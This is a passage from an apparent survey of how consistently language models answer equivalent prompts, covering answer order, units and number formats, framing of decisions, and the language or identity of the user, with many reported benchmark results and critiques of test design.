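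Other parts of the model counteract this by favouring later tokens. Each layer carries a token's existing content forward unchanged. If this content makes up half of each layer's output in the example, the third token's mix after two layers is 32% first token, 24% second and 44% third, so the middle token counts least. Common position encodings also favour recent tokens, because they weaken attention as distance grows. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that these opposing effects together often produce a U-shaped pattern of influence. This may help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long prompts. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found that some activations inside models track position, rising or falling steadily along the prompt, and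 affect where later layers attend.

This explains why order can matter, but not which answer will benefit, because a judge can attend more to an answer without preferring it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that different judges lean towards different positions in the same scoring rubric.

Training data help determine which position a model favours. The clearest evidence comes from retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a query. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned eight base models on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Each resulting retriever favoured the position where the relevant passage had appeared in its training documents. When the passages were spread evenly across positions, the preference largely disappeared. Judges and chatbots may learn position preferences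 in the same way, but this experiment did not test them.

Multiple-choice data could teach similar habits. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had ten models write questions and found that they placed the correct answers unevenly, so developers who train on such questions without shuffling the options would pass the skew on to their own models. A few examples in a prompt can also have this effect. When Li and colleagues put five examples with answers but no reasoning before each question, Qwen3-1.7B's gap between the best and worst answer positions rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

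An option's position and label usually change together, because the first option is also labeled A. *Bits or permutations?* describes a 2023 study that identified the letter labels as a main cause of the bias. On legal questions, however, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered most and the label second. Relabeling the options would therefore remove only part of the effect.

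### The same quantity in different units

The choice of unit can be as arbitrary as the choice of order, but changing the unit also changes the numbers the model has to work with. Atta-Duncan (2026) tested this in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* with 3,600 arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem with an exact answer and then rewrote the quantities, for example 2 m as 200 cm, 0.5 as 1/2, 25% as 0.25 or 12 as "twelve". It used only exact conversions and terminating decimals, so rounding could not change the answer. The original problems and their rewritten versions made 8,600 prompts in total.

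The table gives the share of correct answers after a correction for formatting. The standard form covers all 3,600 problems, while each alternative covers a different 1,000. Qwen3.5-9B appears twice because Atta-Duncan tested it with its weights stored at two levels of precision.

| Model | Standard form | Converted units | Fractions | Scientific notation | Right in every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
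| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.915 | 0.985 | 0.963 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.902 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.886 | 0.935 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.874 | 0.996 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on the standard form ranged from 0.969 to 0.996, but the share of problems that models got right in every form was lower, from 0.848 to 0.981. Problems had only 1.4 alternative forms on average, and adding more could only have lowered the last column or left it unchanged. No model gave consistently wrong answers to more than 10 of the 3,600 problems, so invariance and correctness almost coincide on this test, though they need not for weaker models or harder problems.

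Mistral Small 4 had by far the largest failure. Its accuracy fell from 0.980 to 0.699 when the same problems were given with converted units. In one problem, the model had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but gave the answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers on converted units, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000.

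The question always asked for its answer in the original unit, so the converted version required an extra step. Two prompts with the same meaning and answer can differ in difficulty. The other models handled the extra step well, and Mistral Small 4's errors were concentrated in two of the four problem types, so the result doesn't show that language models in general are bad at converting units.

### A parser that rejected correct answers

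The results would have looked far worse without the correction for formatting. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit, but did not say how to write the number. The program that read the answers accepted "1.494e4" and rejected "1.494 x 10^4", although both mean 14,940. On problems in scientific notation, Mistral Small 4 therefore scored 0.005 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.017. After Atta-Duncan converted the second notation into the first and reran the program, the scores were 0.996 and 0.988.

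The format of the question had affected the format of the answer, and the parser counted that as a wrong answer. Some of the remaining failures aren't arithmetic errors either. The 8-bit Qwen3.5-9B reached the reply length limit on 110 of 1,000 problems in scientific notation, and its accuracy on the other 890 was 0.996. A test of invariance therefore has to compare the values of the answers, not how they are written, and allow replies long enough for the model to finish in every form.

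### Disagreement between number formats

If the forms have the same correct answer, disagreement between them might warn that a model is about to make a mistake. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 problems, asking each question three times. One method varied the number format or unit, and the other varied the wording but kept the numbers the same. Under both methods, whenever all three answers agreed, they were right. Across 1,200 decisions per method, changing the number format or unit produced 122 disagreements, and paraphrasing produced 15. Of the 122 disagreements, 121 were false alarms.

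This is probably because the change of format itself causes the odd answer. If a model solves a problem in metres but fails in centimetres, the answers disagree because the second form is harder for it, even though the first answer was right. There was also little room for improvement, because the consensus across paraphrases already made no errors on these problems. Varying the number format could still help on harder problems.

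### Comparing quantities by rules of thumb

A model could avoid such errors by converting all quantities into one unit before using them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found evidence that models often take a shortcut instead. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct answer depends on the sign of

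$$M = (\log_{10} r_1 - \log_{10} r_2) + (\log_{10} s_1 - \log_{10} s_2),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in metres. If M is positive, the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so M is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Accuracy was high when M was far from zero and fell sharply near it. The errors near zero followed a pattern, whereas they might have looked random if the models had simply found close comparisons difficult. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity over the other. For metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, M explained only 2% of the variation, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. They then replaced the parts of the model's activations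 that tracked the differences in number and unit with values from other questions, and the model's answers tended to change as the new values predicted.

The cues conflict in the example because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. Rewriting 1.2 m as 120 cm removes the conflict, and the larger quantity then has the larger number. A model that relies on these cues can therefore answer correctly in one form and wrongly in another, even if it has learned all the conversion factors. Sasaki and colleagues tested short answers from models of up to 32 billion parameters. They did not test models that write out their reasoning, which can do the conversion explicitly.

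### Where the equivalence ends

Rearranging a list keeps the same items but can change the information conveyed by their order. A list of symptoms may follow the order in which they appeared, and search results may run from most to least relevant. A model may therefore be right to change its answer when such a list is reversed. Adding dates or ranks to the items would make them safe to rearrange.

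The meaning of some multiple-choice options also depends on their position. Hanna and Feng found 78 questions in their MMLU sample with options like "all of the above". With four options, only 3! = 6 of the 24 orders keep such an option last and so preserve its meaning. These options also distort measurements of bias. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 of the questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. When Hanna and Feng left these questions out, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions with the answer at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%, so part of the apparent bias against D came from the questions.

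Rating scales raise a similar problem. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests a scale from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive" and then reverses it, so that 1 means "very positive". A program can convert every answer exactly from one scale to the other. But people usually expect higher numbers to mean more positive ratings, so the reversed scale also tests whether the model can follow an unusual instruction.

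The choice of unit also carries information. "One year" and "365 days" describe the same length of time, leap years aside, but they differ in granularity (how fine the unit is). A builder who promises to finish a house in one year might mean anything from eleven to thirteen months, while one who promises 365 days seems to have counted the days. A model should treat the two promises alike when asked how many days the contract allows, but it could reasonably answer differently when asked how late the house is likely to be.

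Converting between systems of units makes it hard to preserve both the value and the suggested precision. Two metres is about 6.56168 feet, which suggests a much more precise measurement. Rounding to 6.6 feet sounds more natural but adds more than a centimetre. Atta-Duncan mostly avoided this by converting only into exact smaller units, such as metres into centimetres, and by asking for calculations whose answers don't depend on how carefully somebody measured.

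## Framing: wordings that may not ask the same question

When a model answers two wordings differently, it may have made a mistake, or it may have responded to a real difference in what they ask. No conversion factor shows that two wordings ask the same question, as one does for lengths in feet and metres. With units, the only doubt is how precise the numbers are meant to be.

### The disease problem

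In theories of rational choice, equivalent descriptions of a decision should lead to the same choice. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this principle invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. It is the same requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g changes the wording. Their best-known evidence that people violate it comes from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981).

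Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. In the gain version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 people would die under the first programme, and under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die, so both versions seem to offer the same two programmes. Yet 72% chose the first programme in the gain version, and only 22% in the loss version.

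Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. "200 saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, and "400 die" sets it at no deaths. If this is right, whoever words the question can decide which programme most people choose.

### What a speaker's wording reveals

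A listener can learn different things from two descriptions that state the same facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect counts against a listener's rationality only if the listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used. If the listener can, the frame leaks information.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss ground beef, which people rate more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The "lean" label suggests that most beef is less lean, and the "fat" label suggests that most beef is less fatty. Suppose shops use the "lean" label for 80% of the beef that is leaner than average and for 40% of the rest, and the "fat" label otherwise. A shopper who starts with even odds should then conclude from "75% lean" that the beef is leaner than average with probability 2/3, because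 0.8 is twice 0.4. From "25% fat", the probability is only 1/4, because 0.2 is a third of 0.6. A rational shopper could therefore prefer one label to the other. The choice of label would give the shopper no information if shops used the "lean" label at the same rate for both kinds of beef.

As the blog Data Colada explains, the psychologist David Mandel separately argued that people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums, taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Then the certain programme saves between 200 and 600 people in the gain version but at most 200 in the loss version. The gamble saves 200 on average in both, so it makes sense to choose the certain programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the framing effect disappeared.

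A Data Colada replication still found the effect with "exactly" in place, so Mandel's reading can't explain all of it. Leakage is harder to rule out, but it only justifies a different choice if the speaker had a reason for the wording. When a language model is tested, a program usually assigns the frame, so the frame carries no information about the outbreak. But the model doesn't have this information unless the prompt includes it, and most of its training text came from people who did choose their words for a reason. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* similarly argues that breaking a rational norm in a contrived experiment doesn't show that people decide badly in everyday life.

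Even when a frame leaks information, that information may not justify a different answer. For example, a user who asks about an investment and mentions only the chance of losing money may be worried. That is a good reason to discuss the worry, but the worry doesn't change the odds of a loss.

### Testing whether two wordings are equivalent

These arguments suggest a test. A tester can start by listing everything that could happen and checking that both wordings give the same outcome in each case, including cases that one of them leaves unstated. The tester can then show each wording to a separate group of readers and ask about the facts instead of a decision, for example how many people the first programme could save at most, or how fatty most beef is. If the groups' answers differ, the reframing is informative and a different choice may be justified. If their answers match but their choices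 differ, the reframing is harmless and the change of choice is an error. As a further check, the tester can tell readers that a coin toss decided the wording, which should shrink any effect that comes from leakage.

One example from Hwang, Kim and colleagues' *Framing Matters* (2026) would probably fail this test. They reworded scenarios in ways meant to preserve the facts, and the models they tested changed their decisions 28.6% of the time on average. The example rewords "a post with harmful ideology" as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Readers asked whether the post is harmful would probably answer differently depending on the wording, so a model deciding whether to remove it could reasonably make different decisions. A language model rated the rewordings highly for preserving facts, so an automatic check can miss differences like this.

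Hwang and colleagues also tested plain paraphrases, which flipped 18% to 22% of decisions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the same models, rewordings that stressed different values flipped 36% to 47%. More vivid descriptions of an option flipped no more decisions than paraphrases did. A flip rate for framing is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for plain paraphrases.

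### Gambles described as gains or losses

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, which split into the same two groups for framing as for order. By the researchers' measure, conversational models were highly sensitive to the change from gains to losses and reasoning models were not. The 360 people who answered the same questions were closer to the reasoning models.

However, the gain and loss versions in this experiment had different outcomes. One question offered a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and the loss version put "Lose" in front of both amounts. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different events, so a sensible model needn't choose the same option in both. Ge and colleagues scored consistency as

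$$C = 1 - \text{average of } \big|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\big|,$$

where p_gain and p_loss are the probabilities of choosing a particular option in the two versions. The score is highest when the model's preference reverses completely, so it measures equivariance rather than invariance. Reversing is correct for someone who cares only about the average payoff, because 80% of 5,000 is 4,000, which is a better prize than 3,500 but a worse loss. A cautious person might instead take the certain prize in one version and the certain loss in the other. Both choices avoid risk and they don't conflict, yet together they would score zero. The experiment shows that conversational models depart from maximising the average payoff, but not that they contradict themselves.

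Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with a gain wording and a loss wording that described the same outcomes. Each scenario put 600 people, units, hectares or thousands of dollars at risk. The safe option saved a third, and the risky option saved everything or nothing. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards covering cost, timing, the worst case and other details. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, by the number of cards it could open.

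| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Cards narrowed the gap in 17 of 18 cases, but the whole 95% confidence interval was within 10 points of zero in only two. The narrowing may not mean the models became less sensitive to wording, because most cards contained reasons against the gamble. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time without cards, so a general push towards safety would mostly raise the rate of safe choices under loss wording and shrink the gap. The prompt format also changed when cards were available. None of the six models used step-by-step reasoning, so the study can't confirm or refute the difference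 Ge and colleagues found.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap with cards came from the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Without it, GPT-4.1's gap was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. The models may have recognised a famous problem from their training data or responded to the mention of deaths. The gain wording gives only the number saved, so a reader has to infer that the others die.

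Counting choices can also hide an effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the decision model Jev the original framing problem and an edited one. In the original, Jev chose the certain option 100% of the time under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, while the human share fell from 72% to 22%. But loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 percentage points. Jev came close to passing weak invariance, which requires only that the top choice stay the same, but clearly failed the strict version. In the edited problem, loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points, so results from a famous example may not even predict the direction of the effect elsewhere.

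### Two descriptions of a vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger change in choices. The study asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for option A or option B in a scenario where some voters might die depending on the result. Each model answered two wordings of the question 20 times each. Option B received 4.3% of responses under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. Its share rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek models.

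In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. In the second, anyone who chooses B dies if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Wang and Zhang treat the wordings as logically equivalent. The table lists only the outcomes stated in each wording.

| Your vote and the result | First wording | Second wording |
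|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, most choose B | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B, most choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B, most choose B | Not stated | You survive |
| You choose A, exact tie | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose B, exact tie | Not stated | Not stated |

Some of these gaps hardly matter. An exact tie among billions of voters is very unlikely, and most readers of the second wording would assume that people who choose A survive when A wins. But the first wording doesn't state that B's voters survive if B wins, so it gives no reason to choose B. In the second wording, a majority for B saves everyone, which is a reason to choose it. A model that took both prompts literally and cared about other voters could choose A in the first and B in the second without contradicting itself.

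The rise from 4.3% to 68.8% therefore combines an effect of framing with an effect of missing information, and the experiment can't separate them. Stating all the outcomes in both prompts would fix this. Both would then make clear that A is safe whatever other people do, and that a vote for B helps only by protecting others who chose B.

Reasoning seems to reduce the difference. B's share rose from 0.3% to 25.4% among responses with the model's thinking turned on, and from 5.4% to 81.1% among the others. But the two sets of responses probably came from different mixes of models, so the thinking itself may not be the cause.

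### Separating the named answer from the negation

A question can also push a model towards an answer without describing any outcomes. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to "Is this a consumer question?", it may have accepted the suggested category, or it may just favour the word "yes". *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FramingQA, that can distinguish these explanations. In one case, a user wants to bring a small-claims action against a national chain. The correct legal category is "courts", and "consumer" is a tempting wrong one.

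| Category named | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Is this a courts question?" (yes) | "This is not a courts question, correct?" (no) |
| Wrong | "Is this a consumer question?" (no) | "This is not a consumer question, correct?" (yes) |

A model that always answers "yes" gets one question right in each row. A model that accepts whichever category the question names gets the whole first row right and the whole second row wrong. Both score 50%, but they get different sets of questions wrong.

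Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. On yes/no questions, the models averaged 52% to 61% accuracy, little better than always answering "yes". No model answered every version of even one case correctly. That standard is strict because each case has at least 54 versions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 58% of cases. Some errors may also come from ambiguous answers, since "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either "no, it isn't" or "no, that's wrong".

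A yes/no question has to name one of the categories, so it has no neutral version. Kim and colleagues therefore used a neutral baseline, a multiple-choice question about the same case. Accuracy was 55% to 62% on the baseline, 70% to 90% when the framing favoured the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one.

The study also varied whether the question itself or an added premise pointed towards a wrong answer. Gemma 3 4B was right only 29% of the time when the question named a wrong answer, but 78% of the time when the question was neutral and the premise was misleading. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 61% and 67%. All nine models did better with a neutral question and a misleading premise than with the neutral question alone, so the premises may have added useful information as well as changing the framing. The models also had to answer immediately, and reasoning might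 have changed the results.

### Considering the opposite frame

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tries to reduce framing effects without retraining the model. The model first answers the question as written. It then decides whether the question has a positive or negative frame and rewrites it in the opposite one. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering them fairly and consistently, then revises its first answer to follow the guideline. Each question takes four calls to the model instead of one.

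Lim and colleagues tested this on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Its questions describe two people from different groups and ask, for example, which of them did something bad. In the questions they used, the text doesn't give enough information to decide, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is above zero when the model's answers tend to follow a stereotype and below zero when they tend to go against it. Framing disparity is the score on positive questions minus the score on negative ones. For questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 on positive questions and 28.1 on negative ones, a disparity of −41.4. Across eight models, DeFrame reduced the size of the disparity by 92% on average and the bias by 93%.

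Many of these framings are not equivalent either. Lim and colleagues' opening example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but a person can be both rational and emotional. This doesn't matter on BBQ, because "unknown" is correct whichever question the model reads. But a model that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly, so these questions don't test whether a model answers correctly when the text identifies the right person.

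The opposite frame also accounts for only part of the improvement. Lim and colleagues added DeFrame's steps one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B. On disability questions, asking the model to revise its answer cut the size of the disparity from 12.3 to 2.1. Adding the guideline raised it to 3.4, and adding the opposite frame lowered it to 0.2. The opposite frame lowered the disparity only from 2.8 to 2.5 on gender questions and barely changed it on race questions. Asking the model to reconsider may provide much of the benefit with fewer steps.

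### Why nobody can list every framing

DeFrame works best when a question's framing has one obvious opposite, such as good versus bad or more versus less. Most questions can be framed in far more ways. A description of the disease problem could give the number of people saved, the number lost or the share of the town that survives. It could mention either the patients or the cost first, and it could name the victims or only count them. These choices can be combined, and there is no limit on how long a description can be or which facts it can stress.

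No program can list every framing of a question, because no rule decides which wordings belong to the orbit. The number of forms is a lesser obstacle. Ten options have over three million orders, but a program can generate all of them, each exactly once. Whether a wording belongs to the orbit depends on what readers infer from it, and can depend on the purpose too. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are equivalent for calculating how much fat is in a burger, but perhaps not for deciding whether the beef is better than average.

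Small changes in wording can also add up. "The company dismissed 400 workers" can become "the company let 400 workers go", then "the company reduced its staff by 400", then "the company streamlined its workforce". A reader might accept each step as harmless, but the last sentence suggests an improvement and no longer mentions that anyone lost a job. Reordering a list never causes this problem, because the list still has the same items after any number of rearrangements.

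A tester therefore has to choose a sample of framings, and the choice can change the result. When Chandramouli and Gernand compared their original scenarios with two paraphrases of each, GPT-4o-mini's gap between gain and loss wording varied by 35 to 48 points across the versions whenever it could open cards. Training on pairs of prompts, such as matching requests about opposing political views, has the same problem because somebody has to decide which requests match.

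Random sampling helps if the tester specifies how to generate the wordings. Suppose a program writes 59 framings at random and the model gives the same answer to all of them. If 5% or more of the program's framings produced a different answer, this result would occur less than 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. The tester can then be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the program's framings change the answer, but can't conclude the same about framings that users write.

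## Language and persona: features that matter for some requests

The right answer to a question can depend on the language it is asked in or on who is asking, even when the question itself stays the same. The time it takes to boil an egg is the same for everyone in a given kitchen, but the number to call for an ambulance is 112 in Germany and 911 in the United States. A developer therefore can't require every answer to stay the same across languages and users.

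### The answer if one thing had been different

Counterfactual invariance means that the answer would have been the same had the feature been different and everything else equal. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write this requirement for language models as

$$p_\theta(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx p_\theta(H(Y) = h \mid x') \quad \text{for every } h.$$

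The prompts x and x′ differ in only one feature, such as the user's sex. Y is the model's reply, and θ is the model's weights. H extracts what matters in the reply, which Demir and colleagues take to be its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Each possible output h of H should be about equally likely under both prompts. Names and pronouns may differ because H excludes them.

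Suppose a user has an offer of $60,000 for a job that usually pays $70,000 and asks whether to negotiate. The model recommends negotiating in 90% of its replies to a man and 70% of its replies to a woman. With h as "negotiate", the probabilities differ by 20 points, so the model violates the requirement. If the user instead asks which cancer screening to have at 50, the replies should differ. A woman needs to know about cervical and breast screening, a man doesn't need to know about cervical screening, and recommended ages and intervals depend on the country.

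Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ in a person's sex (female or male) or race (black or white), and had GPT-5.6 Sol sort them using rules developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the replies should match. In 379 they should differ, for example when one prompt asks for notable female filmmakers and the other for male ones. In the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either a tailored or a general reply is acceptable.

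Equal averages across groups don't establish counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) warns against inferring it from statistical independence alone. For example, suppose half the men and half the women applying for loans have savings, and the rest have steady jobs. A model that approves only men with savings and women with steady jobs approves 50% of each sex, yet changing the sex on any application would reverse the decision. To detect this, a tester has to change the sex on an application and run the model again.

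### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

When a model reads a question in Chinese, it often reasons in Chinese too, so comparing English with Chinese usually changes both the input language and the reasoning language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied them separately. The study collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgement, and translated each set into the other language. Nine reasoning models then judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. One model condemned wealthy parents in English but sided with them in Chinese when they refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test.

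On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved a model's share of guilty verdicts by 7.16 percentage points on average, and changing the dilemma's language moved it by 3.46. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were 6.88 and 3.34. Most models were more lenient when both languages were Chinese. They still ranked considerations such as care and loyalty in much the same order in every combination of languages, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88, so they seem to have judged less harshly without adopting different values.

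The two languages mattered more equally when Li and colleagues counted flipped verdicts instead of measuring the change in the share. Depending on the model and dataset, changing the reasoning language flipped between 0.56 and 1.15 times as many verdicts as changing the dilemma's language. The two measures can differ because verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out in the share, as in the loan example. Claude Sonnet 4's share moved by less than 3 points when either language changed, but as many as 19% of its verdicts flipped. The reasoning language probably has the larger effect on the share because it pushes more of the verdicts in the same direction.

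The experiment also changed more than the language. To make models reason in Chinese, the researchers used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which give the model a persona. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it, so persona may explain part of it.

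### What translation can lose

Translation can add or remove facts that bear on the answer. Chinese has separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother, so someone translating "my brother refuses to lend me money" often has to guess which is meant, and in a dilemma about family duty the difference may matter. Finnish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so translating an English story into Finnish can hide a character's sex, and anyone translating it back then has to guess. A developer who has every question translated into English before the model reads it can therefore change the meaning of some questions.

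Style can change too. The Reddit posts Li and colleagues used are in casual English, while their Chinese dilemmas come from formal prose. When they repeated the experiment with Google Translate, the reasoning language again had about twice the effect on the share of guilty verdicts. One translator's habits therefore probably didn't cause the result, but any translator can lose the same nuance.

### One ballot in four languages

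Swiss referendums avoid some of these problems because the government publishes official information on every federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions, which left eight models to compare. The table shows the share of referendums on which each model voted the same way in every language, and its share of yes votes in each language. Refusals don't count as disagreement.

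| Model | Same vote in every language | German, yes | French, yes | Italian, yes | Romansh, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
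| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral's jump from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh is less certain than it looks because the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The 82% comes from about 28 answers and would fall to about 48% if every refusal counted as a no. Refusals don't explain Llama's preference for yes in Italian.

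Qwen and Grok have the same score for different reasons. Grok votes no on almost everything. If its votes in the four languages were unrelated but the share of yes votes in each stayed the same, all four would still match on about 61% of referendums, compared with about 12% for Qwen. GPT-5.4 may score high because it remembered the referendum results, which are the same in every language. In German it chose the winning side 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in how often models matched the results of referendums held after their release, but the samples of these later referendums were small.

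French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, but the differences between the models' French and German answers didn't follow that pattern, so they are hard to defend as local adaptation. Across the 48 referendums, the gap between the models' French and German answers had a correlation of −0.23 with the gap between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons. The correlation was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a weak link.

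### When a local answer is correct

A drug works the same way in different countries, but screening guidelines may differ. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool that adds about 50 variables to bone density, sex and age. A model that follows each country's guidelines gives different answers without being biased.

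A test that doesn't account for this can mark a correct answer wrong. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave women in India advice on sexual and reproductive health. A benchmark built around Western norms penalised the chatbot's dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and its breastfeeding advice for leaving out US federal law.

However, a user's language is a poor guide to their country. A question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes between keeping answers consistent across languages and adapting them to the user. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical US answer in every language is consistent but doesn't account for where the user comes from.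 A tester can check both by asking for the ambulance number in English and in German, first as a user in Berlin and then as one in Boston. The answer should change with the city but not with the language. If the user doesn't mention a place, the model can ask for one or state which country its answer is for.

Models that answer differently in different languages could be following local opinion. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested this with 13 open models and dilemmas that people had judged in each of six languages. They scored how well the models' verdicts matched the local judgements, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Models that adapted well to each community should have scored about equally in all six, unless people disagreed much more among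 themselves in some languages. Much of the variation therefore looks like weaker performance outside English.

Experts disagree about how much an answer should adapt to the language of the question. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether the language of a medical question should influence the answer. About 81% of anthropologists favoured adapting to the culture of the language, compared with 46% of medical professionals and 39% of researchers in natural language processing. Among medical professionals, support ranged from 35% in Germany to 57% in the United States. But respondents had to choose one general rule, which would have been hard for someone who wants the same drug facts everywhere but local screening guidelines and a culturally familiar tone.

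### Auditing who the user is

"Persona" can mean either who the user is or the character that a prompt assigns to the model. "I'm a cardiologist" describes the person who will read the answer, while "Answer as a cardiologist" describes how the model should behave. Changing the user's identity tests whether the model treats users fairly, and changing the assigned character tests how a role affects the model's work.

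In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) audited how two language models treat different users. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and put a short self-description before each, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The descriptions covered eight identities, which combined two ages, two sexes and two origins (US-born or immigrant). GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered every request once for each identity, in a fixed format of about 150 words, and neither refused any. The researchers then counted polite phrases, negative words and hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and measured how positive each reply sounded.

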